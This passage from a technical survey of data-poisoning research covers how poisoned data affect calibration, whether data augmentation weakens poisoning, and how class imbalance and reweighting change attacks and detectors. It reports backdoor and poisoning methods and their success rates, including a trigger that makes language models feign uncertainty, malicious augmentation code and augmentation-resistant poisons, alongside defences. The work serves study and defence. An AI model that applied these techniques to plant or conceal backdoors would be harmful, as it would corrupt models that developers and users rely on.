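There is little direct evidence on how poisoned training data affect calibration. Most poisoning experiments measure attack success and clean accuracy but not calibration error. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) reviews earlier attacks on uncertainty estimates and names only one that used poisoning, the 2023 attack just described.

Many attacks alter the input to a finished model. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) changed ImageNet test images by at most 2 out of 255 per pixel. This raised a version of the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted label. The result shows how fragile confidence can be, but the experiment did not test poisoned training data. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) applies the word "poisoned" to web pages with planted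 content that a model reads at test time, not to training data. With one kind of planted evidence, accuracy was 36.6% while average confidence was 76.0%.

One result from this work does carry over. Obadinma and colleagues proved that if the predicted labels stay fixed, the ECE can't exceed 1 − q/K for a model with accuracy q and K classes. The ECE reaches this limit when the model has full confidence in every wrong answer and the least possible confidence in every right one. For ten classes and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.91, so accuracy alone guarantees very little about calibration, however the attacker changes the confidence.

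### Random flips in a language task

The most detailed measurements of training-time effects come from Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026). *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* is about a fine-tuning method rather than poisoning. The method saves memory by estimating the gradient from loss values alone. They compared ordinary runs with "clipped" runs, which limit how much any single example can change the parameters. The task, SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They randomly flipped some of the labels of 1,536 examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on them.

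Without clipping, flipping 10% of the labels made the model underconfident. Its ECE was 0.070 and its test accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 0.032 and 80.4% when the researchers left out the flipped examples. For three classes, the formula above becomes c′ = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c)/2, which predicts a gap of about 0.07 for a model that is right 80% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since the model was not perfectly calibrated even without the flipped examples, and the flips also lowered its accuracy.

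The clipped model was overconfident even on clean data, and the flipped labels slightly improved its calibration, lowering its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.120 to 0.114.

The researchers also measured the ECE separately on examples with true labels and examples with flipped labels. In both cases, they counted a prediction as correct if it matched the label in the training set.

| Labels flipped | Clipped, true labels | Clipped, flipped labels | Unclipped, flipped labels |
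|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.094 | 0.735 | – |
| 30% | 0.049 | 0.616 | 0.344 |
| 50% | – | 0.148 | 0.120 |

A high error on the flipped examples is desirable here because it means the model confidently gives an answer other than the false label, usually the true one. At 30% flips, the unclipped model had the lower error on these examples because it had partly memorised the false labels. A developer choosing the model better calibrated to the flipped labels would therefore have picked the unclipped model, although its test accuracy was 68.1%, against 73.7% for the clipped model.

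Removing the difficult correctly labelled examples, about 15% of the data, had an effect of similar size and made the unclipped model overconfident. Its ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.057, and the share of predictions with more than 93% confidence rose from about 23% to over 53%. An attacker might get a similar result by adding many easy, correctly labelled examples to a dataset, but this experiment didn't test that.

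These runs used random noise, so they don't show what a designed attack would do. No study in this section compares the calibration error of dirty-label and clean-label attacks on the same data and model, so we can't yet use calibration measurements to distinguish the two.

### A backdoor that changes only the uncertainty

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that lowers a language model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. For questions with the trigger, one part of the loss pushed the options towards equal probability, while another kept the model's original answer the most probable. With six options, confidence then falls to little more than 17%, so a model that is right 70% of the time would be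 underconfident by more than 50 percentage points.

When the trigger was a short string of text, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. But an attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the model's uncertainty even slightly. A trigger with no real effect would do that by chance on about half the questions, at least when uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. On medical questions, which the fine-tuning data did not include, the success rate was only 57.2% for Mistral-7B but still high for the other three models.

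The backdoor was hard to remove from Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on 2,000 further clean questions left its success rate at 100%, and deleting suspicious words from the prompt left it at 98%. Setting the smallest 20% of the parameters to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

This attacker chose the loss function as well as the data. Someone who can only insert training examples could probably get a similar effect by repeating each triggered question with different answers, giving the original answer slightly more often than any other. Most of those labels would be false, so this would be a dirty-label attack.

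### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of labels, such as {cat, dog}, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The developer trains a model, applies it to held-out examples and records the probability the model gives each example's true label. The developer then picks a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new input, the set contains every label whose probability reaches the threshold, so a larger set means more uncertainty.

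The guarantee holds even for a bad model, as long as the held-out and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) explains that poisoned training data therefore can't break the guarantee while exchangeability holds, because the developer computes the scores after training. A damaged model gives larger prediction sets instead. An attacker who knows the held-out examples can still break the guarantee by making the model behave differently on them than on new inputs.

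But the guarantee is an average over all inputs, which leaves individual sets open to attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made networks trained from scratch look more certain about chosen inputs. They altered 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 out of 255. With the simplest scoring method, the average set for the chosen inputs shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to barely more than one. Random noise shrank the sets by less than 32%. Coverage and the predicted labels stayed nearly the same, so neither would have alerted the developer. A faster version of the attack shrank the sets by 46%, and still by 34% to 39% when tested against three defences designed for ordinary poisoning.

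Prediction sets may also help a defender detect poisoning. According to *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), an effective trigger attack causes prediction sets that would normally overlap to share no labels, which should rarely happen without an attack.

### When the recalibration data are poisoned too

Developers often correct a model's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the model's scores by one number, T, chosen so that confidence fits a held-out dataset. This never changes which class has the highest score.

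If the held-out data are clean, temperature scaling can repair the damage from uniform flips. In the two-class example, T = 0.62 raises the confidence from 86% back to 95%. If the held-out data contain the same 10% of flipped labels, the model already fits them, so T stays at 1 and the error of 0.09 remains. An attacker can also poison only the held-out data. Flipping 10% of the held-out labels leads the developer to choose T = 1.62, which lowers a clean model's confidence from 95% to 86%. Held-out sets are usually small, so this takes few flips, for example 100 in a set of 1,000, compared with 5,000 in a training set of 50,000. Temperature scaling cannot repair a failure in one small region, even with clean held-out data, because T is the same for every input.

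In conformal prediction, poisoning moves the threshold. With 1,000 held-out examples and 90% coverage, the threshold lies near the 100th-lowest score. If an attacker adds 100 mislabelled examples with scores close to zero, the threshold moves to near the 110th-lowest of 1,100 scores, which is only the 10th-lowest clean score. Coverage on clean inputs rises to about 99%, and the prediction sets include more unnecessary labels. Adding correctly labelled examples that the model finds easy moves the threshold the other way, but has much less effect per example. A hundred of them lower coverage only to 89%, and lowering it to 80% takes 1,000.

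Several methods limit this damage. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski) bounds how far altered inputs or labels can move the scores, but Scholten and Günnemann point out that its guarantee does not cover inserted or deleted examples. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on coverage when several organisations pool their calibration and some are malicious.

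Scholten and Günnemann protect both datasets by splitting them. They train a separate classifier on each part of the training data and score a label by how many classifiers vote for it, so one inserted example can change only one vote. They also build a prediction set from each part of the held-out data and keep the labels that appear in enough of these sets. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 held-out images and a coverage target of 90%. All three versions met this target on clean data.

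| Data under attack | Parts | Changes allowed | Sets that provably lose no label | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 22 | 4 | over 93% | 0.94 |
| Training | 100 | 4 | over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 100 training, 40 held-out | 3 in each | over 31% | 3.41 |

Protecting the training data requires much larger sets, which contain about three of the ten possible labels on average. The guarantee also covers only very small attacks. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so four changes amount to two altered images, while the attack by Li and colleagues altered roughly 1,000. However, these figures describe the worst case, and many sets without a guarantee might not change under a real attack.

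## Does data augmentation weaken poisoning?

Many attacks on image models depend on the exact pixel values of the poisoned images. Developers usually shift, crop or flip every training image at random on each pass through the data, so that the network learns to recognise a frog wherever it is in the frame. They use this practice, called data augmentation, to raise accuracy, but it also changes the pixel values of the poisoned images.

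Data augmentation can weaken poisoning or strengthen it. A random shift of the image may ruin a poison that works only through finely tuned noise or a patch in one fixed place. But if the poison survives, the network trains on a slightly different version of it in every pass. This makes the poison harder to memorise as a single odd picture, and makes the attacker's pattern more useful for fitting it.

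### Crops and flips

Geiping and colleagues measured how much random crops and flips weaken gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1%. Poisons designed without accounting for augmentation succeeded every time when the victim trained on unaltered images, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim used random crops and flips.

The researchers then designed the poisons to survive these changes. At each design step, they randomly shifted, cropped and sometimes flipped every poison, and compared the gradient of the altered copies with the gradient they wanted. They then backpropagated through the alteration to adjust the original pixels. This minimises the same mismatch as before, averaged over random alterations, so the attacker needs to anticipate only the kind of alteration the victim will use, not the exact crops. The success rate rose to 91.25%.

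Feature collision also works less well with augmentation. An earlier table showed its success rate under several ordinary training practices combined, and Schwarzschild and colleagues' detailed results partly separate the effects of these practices. When they added augmentation and rescaled the pixel values but kept the original optimiser, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 42% and convex polytope's from 88% to 37%. They made these changes in pretraining, so augmentation probably helped by making the network's features less sensitive to small pixel changes.

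Two clean-label backdoors fared worse in the same tests, this time with the standard optimiser. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell from 69% to 11%, and the label-consistent attack's fell from 86% to 1%. The label-consistent trigger was a patch three pixels wide in the lower right corner, where cropping can easily cut it off. If each crop shifts the image by up to two pixels in each direction, with all shifts equally likely, the patch stays whole in only 36% of copies, and flipping moves it to the other side in half of those.

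Turner and colleagues had also found that augmentation can weaken a trigger placed in one corner of the image, so they tried the pattern in all four corners. In their test on the frog class, augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless but made the four-corner trigger more effective than it was without augmentation. They suggest that augmented images are harder to classify, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

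### Mixing images and their labels

Some augmentations combine training examples. Mixup averages two images and averages their labels in the same proportion:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ = 0.7, a truck mixed with a deer becomes a double exposure with the label "70% truck, 30% deer". CutMix instead pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and sets the label by area, so a deer image with 30% of its area covered by a piece of a truck image is labeled "30% truck, 70% deer". Cutout blacks out a rectangle and leaves the label unchanged.

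Cross-entropy splits in the same proportion as the label:

ℓ(x̂, ŷ) = λ ℓ(x̂, y₁) + (1 − λ) ℓ(x̂, y₂).

At ε = 1%, a poisoned image is mixed with a clean one 99% of the time. The model therefore usually trains on the poison blended with an unrelated image, and the poison's label gets only part of the weight. Mixing two images equally also halves the attacker's noise, from 16 out of 255 to 8, and mixing four equally cuts it to 4.

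Augmentation should weaken feature collision the most, because each poison has to match one exact point in feature space. Convex polytope attacks tolerate more change because their poisons surround the target. Gradient matching only requires the combined gradient of many poisons to point in roughly the right direction, though mixing changes both the images and the labels used to compute that gradient.

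Mixup fades a patch trigger and reduces the share of the poisoned image's label by the same factor, so the patch still predicts the label. CutMix sometimes covers the patch but leaves part of the image and part of its label, so the network must then learn what the class itself looks like.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested whether augmentation weakens poisoning by adding a small patch to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of one class. With a tenth of the class patched (1% of the training set), the attack succeeded 57% of the time under ordinary training, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. With the whole class patched (10% of the training set), it succeeded 100% of the time with or without mixup, but only 36% with CutMix. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to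 94% when the whole class was patched, because the network no longer relied on the patch to recognise the class.

Those figures average only four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 20 runs and added four other clean-label attacks. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on 10% of the class | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |
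| Patch on the whole class | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |

CutMix can also help in *self-supervised* learning, where a network learns features from unlabelled images. A variant of CutMix lowered backdoor success at ε = 0.5% and 1%, according to *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023).

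### An attacker who expects the mixing

None of the attackers in that table prepared for mixup or CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues also tested gradient matching with an attacker who designs the poisons on a network trained with the victim's own augmentation. They used CIFAR-10 at ε = 1%, with pixel changes of up to 16, and every victim also used crops and flips. MaxUp, in the last row, makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

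| Augmentation added | Success, attacker unprepared | Success, attacker prepared | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

An attacker who prepares for mixup regains much of the success rate that mixup took away. Four-way mixup appears to stop almost every attack by an unprepared attacker, but a prepared one succeeds more than half the time. CutMix seems to do better against a prepared attacker, but each figure comes from 20 runs, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. According to the researchers, CutMix is more resilient because the attacker cannot know where the rectangle will fall, whereas mixup always leaves the whole poison faintly visible.

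The claim of no accuracy loss in the paper's title roughly holds for CutMix and two-way mixup, which lower accuracy by about half a point. The two strongest defences in the table lower it by between four and six points. On ImageNet, two-way mixup reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%, in ten trials each. The attacker had again not prepared for the defence.

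### Does a false label make a difference?

All the attacks so far in this section, including the plain patch, use correct labels, and none of the experiments compares them with dirty-label attacks under the same augmentation. How these attacks work suggests that crops and flips hurt clean-label attacks more. Many clean-label poisons depend on fine noise that makes a correctly labelled image hard to classify, and augmentation can destroy this noise. Dirty-label attacks use false labels, which remain false after cropping as long as the object is still in view.

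In the small backdoor model from the section on triggers, suppose the trigger survives in 36% of the augmented copies and is absent from the rest. A dirty-label attacker then needs 17 poisons instead of 7. A clean-label attacker whose altered images still fool the classifier also needs 17. This clean-label attacker needs 176 if augmentation weakens the noise until the classifier is undecided about those images, and 3,371 if augmentation removes the noise altogether. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions for real networks.

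Mixing can weaken dirty-label attacks as well, because it blends the false label with another image's label. Borgnia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that mixup prevents networks from memorising corrupted labels. But mixing still leaves a mismatch between image and label, so a trigger that predicts the false label remains useful to the network.

### Unlearnable examples

Mixing training examples dilutes a poison with clean data, so it should do little against unlearnable examples, where every image carries the publisher's noise (ε = 100%). *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which introduced one common version, found that mixup, CutMix and cutout partly removed noise made separately for each image. These augmentations were far less effective when all images of a class shared one noise pattern.

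Mixup may preserve the shortcut exactly. If a linear function can compute the label from the noise, its output for a mixture of two images is the same mixture of their labels, which is the training target in mixup.

*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) compared many alterations on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss, and targeted adversarial noise, which misleads a trained network.

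| Alteration in training | Clean training data | Error-minimising noise | Targeted adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| CutMix | 94.8% | 15.4% | 26.8% |
| Mixup | 95.0% | 16.8% | 40.5% |
| Conversion to grey | 92.8% | 69.3% | 26.4% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 90.9% | 87.8% | 90.3% |

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, nearly undoes both kinds of protection. Removing colour works against only one, so the best alteration depends on where the noise carries its signal.

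A developer can also search for an alteration that breaks the shortcut. Since a shortcut keeps the training loss low, an alteration that raises the loss sharply has probably broken it. UEraser uses this idea early in training by making several altered copies of each image and keeping the one with the highest loss. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) tested this earlier method on six kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. It restored accuracy to between 84% and 90%, compared with 92% when the same method trained on clean data.

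Their own method uses gradients to learn a sequence of alterations chosen from a larger set. A sequence learned on error-minimising noise reached 80% on that noise, slightly more than the 77% reached by choosing at random from the same set. But a defence tuned to one poison can do worse than an untuned one against another. On autoregressive noise, the same learned sequence reached only 22%, while random choices reached 48%.

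Publishers of protected images can also design the noise to resist augmentation. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression raised accuracy on four kinds of unlearnable data by an average of 38%, but that designing the noise through a differentiable version of JPEG made it much more robust. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes noise that withstands crops, mixup, CutMix, conversion to greyscale and JPEG. With the noise in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), accuracy often stayed close to random guessing under augmentation and methods built to remove such noise.

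### Augmentation as a way in

Developers usually take augmentation code from public libraries, and that code may alter every image and label in the training set. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed three ways malicious augmentation code could plant a backdoor while the stored dataset stays clean.

In the simplest attack, the augmentation code occasionally rotates an image by 45 degrees and changes its label to the attacker's class. This is a dirty-label attack, and the rotation is its trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 100% of test images, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack. The victim's own random flips and shifts did not stop the attack. Rance and colleagues point out that later augmentation is less likely to help here because it does not undo the rotation.

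The second attack hides the backdoor in an image generator meant to produce new variants of each training image. Given a handwritten 1, the generator sometimes returns a 0 with a trigger on it, and the image keeps the label "1". A careful annotator would call that image a 0, so the attack is dirty-label by the definition used here, although the researchers call it clean-label because nobody edits a label. The trigger worked up to 99.65% of the time on MNIST, but clean accuracy fell from 99% to 83%, which a developer would notice.

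Their third attack leaves both images and labels plausible. It uses a malicious version of AugMix, a standard augmentation method that blends several randomly altered versions of an image. The malicious version chooses the supposedly random settings so that the batch's gradient resembles that of a batch with a conventional backdoor, much as in gradient matching. After ten clean passes through CIFAR-10 and ten such batches, the trigger worked 95.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. The code also has to train a stand-in network alongside the victim's, which takes noticeable time, and a careful reader of the source would notice it.

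Generated images are also becoming a common way to enlarge small datasets. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on six small datasets in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, adding four generated images for every original and poisoning 20% of the target class. Attacks designed for natural photographs were mostly weaker on the generated images. The average success rate of COMBAT, one of the strongest, fell from 22.7% to 7.9%. Several others had barely worked on the natural images either, at least under the researchers' requirement that the trigger be invisible.

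Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to how confidently a clean model still recognises the true class after the attacker adds the trigger. When this confidence is higher, the image is easier to classify without the trigger, so a model trained on it is less likely to learn the trigger. On a dataset of ten ImageNet classes, the confidence was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones. But on a dataset of pets it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, while COMBAT's success rate fell from 18% to 4%, so the explanation seems incomplete.

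Their own attack adds the trigger inside the generator, Stable Diffusion, by rescaling and shifting its internal representation partway through making the image. It succeeded 71.7% of the time on average, ranging from 40% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10. Twenty people tried to pick the poisoned image out of five and were wrong 80% of the time, the same as guessing.

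### How much protection to expect

CutMix is worth using on image data from an untrusted source, since it barely lowers accuracy and reduced the success of every backdoor in the 20-run tests by more than three quarters. But those backdoors were not designed to withstand it. A pattern repeated across the whole image might still work, because a pasted rectangle would usually leave some of it visible. None of these experiments tested such a pattern against CutMix.

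Stronger protection is possible, but it involves a tradeoff. When Borgnia and colleagues combined MaxUp with random noise on every pixel, even the prepared gradient-matching attack stopped working. They also proved that averaging k images before adding noise makes a bound on any one example's influence k times tighter. With four-way mixing and noise of scale 16/255, though, the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything for CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values, and the bound allows one example to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^12,000. The protection they measured is therefore an experimental result against one attack, and a better attack could still get past it.

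## How does class imbalance change the attack?

Most real training sets contain far more examples of some classes than of others. In the traffic recordings behind *Poisoned Acoustics*, about 8,100 of the 9,600 clips contain cars, 260 contain trucks and 220 contain bicycles, so the imbalance ratio ρ is about 37. Forty-eight false labels amount to only 0.5% of these clips. But the training set has only about 182 trucks, so an attacker who relabels 48 of them as cars reaches a within-class rate of 26%. (As a share of the training clips alone, ε is about 0.7%, if the study split every class in the same proportion.)

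Imbalance also makes the damage harder to see in overall accuracy. Trucks make up 2.7% of the clips, so a model that goes from getting every truck right to getting every truck wrong loses only 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy if nothing else changes. The average of the six classes' separate accuracies would fall by 16.7 points. According to the paper, its bound on the loss of accuracy holds for any method of attack, but the bound fails if the poisons also harm other classes.

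### Did the false labels cause the failure?

The earlier figure of 95.7% of trucks mistaken for cars is an average over three runs of one small network, whose overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 flips may not have caused these mistakes. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so if the clean model got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles, and those could all have been trams.

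The paper states that the clean model classified approximately 0% of the trucks as cars. If that model had classified the trucks correctly, getting 95.7% of them wrong after poisoning would have cut overall accuracy by 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Either the poisoned model happened to gain as much on other classes, or the clean model was already misclassifying most trucks as something other than cars.

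The larger attacks also suggest that the network had barely learned the class. Success was 94.9% with 96 flips and 95.7% with 192. The training set has fewer than 192 trucks, so the last attack may have relabelled all of them. If it did, the model had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from, yet it did no worse on trucks than a model with 134. Under the density rule, 134 true labels should outweigh 48 false ones unless the network can hardly tell trucks from cars.

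In a second experiment, the attacker also put a white square on the 48 relabelled spectrograms, the pictures of sound that the network takes as input. This trigger had no effect. The model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without it, which is consistent with 37 of 39 test trucks. According to the paper, poisoning a small class destroys the class and makes the trigger redundant. But a model that had never learned to recognise trucks would produce the same result. The clean model's predictions for each class would show which explanation is right.

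### Relabelling rare classes as the common one

Lin, Yu and colleagues (*RPP*, 2026) give better evidence because they varied ρ directly. They cut nine of MNIST's ten digit classes to a fraction of their size, put a trigger on some images from those nine, and labelled these images as the tenth class, which they left at full size. With the number of poisoned images fixed, the trigger worked more often as ρ rose.

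The attack also worked more often at a fixed ε, which is a harder test for the attacker. At ρ = 200 the training set shrinks to about 6,200 images, so ε = 0.3% allows the attacker about 18 poisons, compared with 180 in the full set of 60,000. The table shows success rates at that ε for triggers of different strengths, measured by the trigger's length as a vector.

| Trigger strength | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
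|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3% | 15.4% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 49.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

A model trained mostly on one class tends to choose that class when it is unsure, and such answers count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. This bias may explain much of the rise in the first row, but it can't explain the second row, where success at ρ = 100 is 77 points higher than with the faintest trigger. On CIFAR-10, a stronger trigger succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at every ρ, including on balanced data, so imbalance helps only when an attack doesn't already succeed almost every time.

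When classes are imbalanced, the number of poisons needed depends on the direction of relabelling. In the small backdoor model from the section on triggers, images from other classes score −3 for the target class, and seven dirty-label poisons are enough. In a simple logistic model, making one class 2.7 times as large as another adds about 1 to its score. Five poisons are then enough to move an image from the rare class to the common class, where its score starts at −2, but the reverse takes nine because the score starts at −4.

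### A detector based on noise

Lin and colleagues also found that imbalance makes poisons harder to detect. Many detectors compare an example with the rest of its class, and a class with few examples gives unreliable statistics. Their own detector, RPP, scores each image separately. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, adds random noise e to an image x, and records the largest change in any class's probability:

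score(x) = average over e of maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + e)|.

Noise usually changes the network's output less when the image contains a trigger the network has learned, so poisoned images tend to get low scores. The defender scores 100 images known to be clean and sets the threshold at the value that about 5% of them fall below. RPP flags every suspect image that scores at or below this threshold.

The table compares RPP with three earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 for a simple patch trigger. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images detected, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

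| Detector | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering (looks for odd clusters in feature space) | 98% / 3% | 51% / 4% | 39% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| SCALE-UP (multiplies pixel values and checks the prediction) | 100% / 19% | 96% / 84% | 91% / 45% | 67% / 54% |
| IBD-PSC (scales the network's parameters and checks the prediction) | 99% / 5% | 91% / 14% | 85% / 12% | 52% / 18% |
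| RPP | 99% / 6% | 97% / 3% | 100% / 9% | 83% / 14% |

RPP holds up best here, but its average detection rate across ten kinds of backdoor still fell from 95% on balanced data to 59% at ρ = 200. False alarms are also a problem. If nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes shrink to 25 images each, the training set has about 5,200 images, and ε = 0.3% means 16 poisons. At the rates in the table, RPP would catch 13 of them and wrongly flag about 745 clean images. If many of those clean images belonged to the rare classes, deleting them could do more harm than the attack.

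In theory, RPP should wrongly flag no more than about 6% of clean images. This held when the calibration and test images came from the same clean pool. In the detection experiments, RPP wrongly flagged up to 25%, perhaps because a network's outputs are steadier on images it has trained on. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is guaranteed to catch any poison with a large enough trigger, but their proof shows only the converse, that a poison with a low score must have a large trigger.

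### When imbalance hinders the attacker

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, argue that imbalance makes backdoors harder to train. Their attacker controls the whole training process and wants the trigger to work on images from every class. The attacker picks the images to poison at random, so most come from the common classes. In a version of CIFAR-10 with ρ = 50, where class sizes shrink steadily from 5,000 to 100, about 36% of the poisoned images would come from the largest class and less than 1% from the smallest. The network therefore trains on few examples in which the trigger must override the features of a rare class.

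The attacker in Lin and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by taking all the poisons from the rare classes, and also gives them the label the model already favours. The two papers therefore describe different attacks, and their conclusions are compatible.

For dirty-label attacks, the difficulty that Pang and colleagues describe barely appears in their own results. WaNet, an earlier attack that warps the image slightly, succeeded 95–97% of the time whether the target class was common or rare, and it did no worse on images from rare classes than on others. In their main tests, Pang and colleagues used only one value of ρ for each dataset, so those results don't show how success changes with imbalance. They also measured a second obstacle, the strong augmentation that developers use to help rare classes. Doubling the strength of the augmentation applied to the poisons lowered their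 own attack's success from 97.7% to 90.5% on images from rare classes, and from 98.8% to 93.1% on images from common ones.

Clean-label attacks did much worse when the target class was rare. On CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack's success rate averaged 86.7% for common target classes and 33.7% for rare ones. On a version of CIFAR-100 with ρ = 10, it was 41.0% for common targets and 4.6% for rare ones.

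One reason is the limit noted earlier for a clean-label attacker who alters existing images, which must all come from the target class. If nine classes have n images each and the tenth has ρn, a rare class makes up this share of the data:

n / (ρn + 9n) = 1 / (ρ + 9).

If a clean-label attacker can only alter existing images of the target class, the highest ε he can reach falls from 10% in balanced data to 5.3% at ρ = 10 and 0.48% at ρ = 200. Turner and colleagues often succeeded with 75 altered images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, but at ρ = 200 a rare class has only 25 images. A dirty-label attacker can relabel images from any other class. Lin and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against a rare target class by relabeling at ε = 0.3%. A clean-label attacker who can submit new images of the rare class also avoids the limit.

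Scarcity is only part of the explanation, though. The success rate of another clean-label attack, which overlays a wave pattern, fell only from 95.5% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100, although the rarest classes there have just 50 images.

### Weights and copies

Developers often compensate for imbalance by giving rare classes more weight in the loss. A common rule weights each example by N/n, where n is the size of its class and N is the size of the largest class. Developers can instead train on N/n copies of each example, which *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) treats as equivalent to weighting.

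Both methods multiply poisons along with clean examples, and the multiplier depends only on the label a poison carries. After weighting, each of the K classes has the same total weight. If all the poisons carry the same label, their share of the total weight is therefore

(within-class rate) / K.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images of a common class and 100 of a rare one, and the attacker alters or relabels ten images. Either way, ε is about 0.1%.

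| Ten poisons | Label type | Weight of each poison | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common images labelled as the rare class | Dirty | 91 | 4.5% |
| Rare images labelled as the common class | Dirty | 1 | 0.05% |
| Altered rare images with their true label | Clean | 100 | 5% |
| Altered common images with their true label | Clean | 1 | 0.05% |

In the first row, the ten poisons together count as much as 908 common images, so they could outweigh a region containing 500 common images. The third row shows the same effect for correct labels. If the attacker uses feature collision to place ten altered rare images among common ones in feature space, those ten images influence the boundary as much as 1,000 common images.

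Weighting makes the attack in the second row harder, because each of the 90 rare images that keep their true label counts 111 times. With the same weights in the traffic data, the 134 correctly labelled trucks would have more than a hundred times the total weight of the 48 false labels.

A backdoor that relabels images in the same direction should be weakened less, because none of the heavily weighted clean images contains the trigger. Lin and colleagues tested a related method, logit adjustment, which corrects each class's score for how common the class is. It lowered the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 94.3% at ρ = 200, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% at ρ = 10.

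False labels can also distort the class weights, because developers calculate them from the labels. If an attacker adds 900 common images labelled as the rare class, the class appears to have 1,000 examples, and the weight of each genuine rare image drops from 100 to 10. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) warns that accidental labelling errors can cause the same mismatch between apparent and true class sizes. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) instead rebalances according to how well the network currently fits each class, and reports that this is more robust to false labels than using class sizes.

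Removing the false labels first is harder in a rare class. Networks learn common classes earlier, so correctly labelled rare examples can also have a high loss. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) found that loss is therefore an unreliable sign of mislabelling. A developer who discards high-loss examples may delete the correctly labelled images that counteract the poisons.

### Rare groups inside ordinary classes

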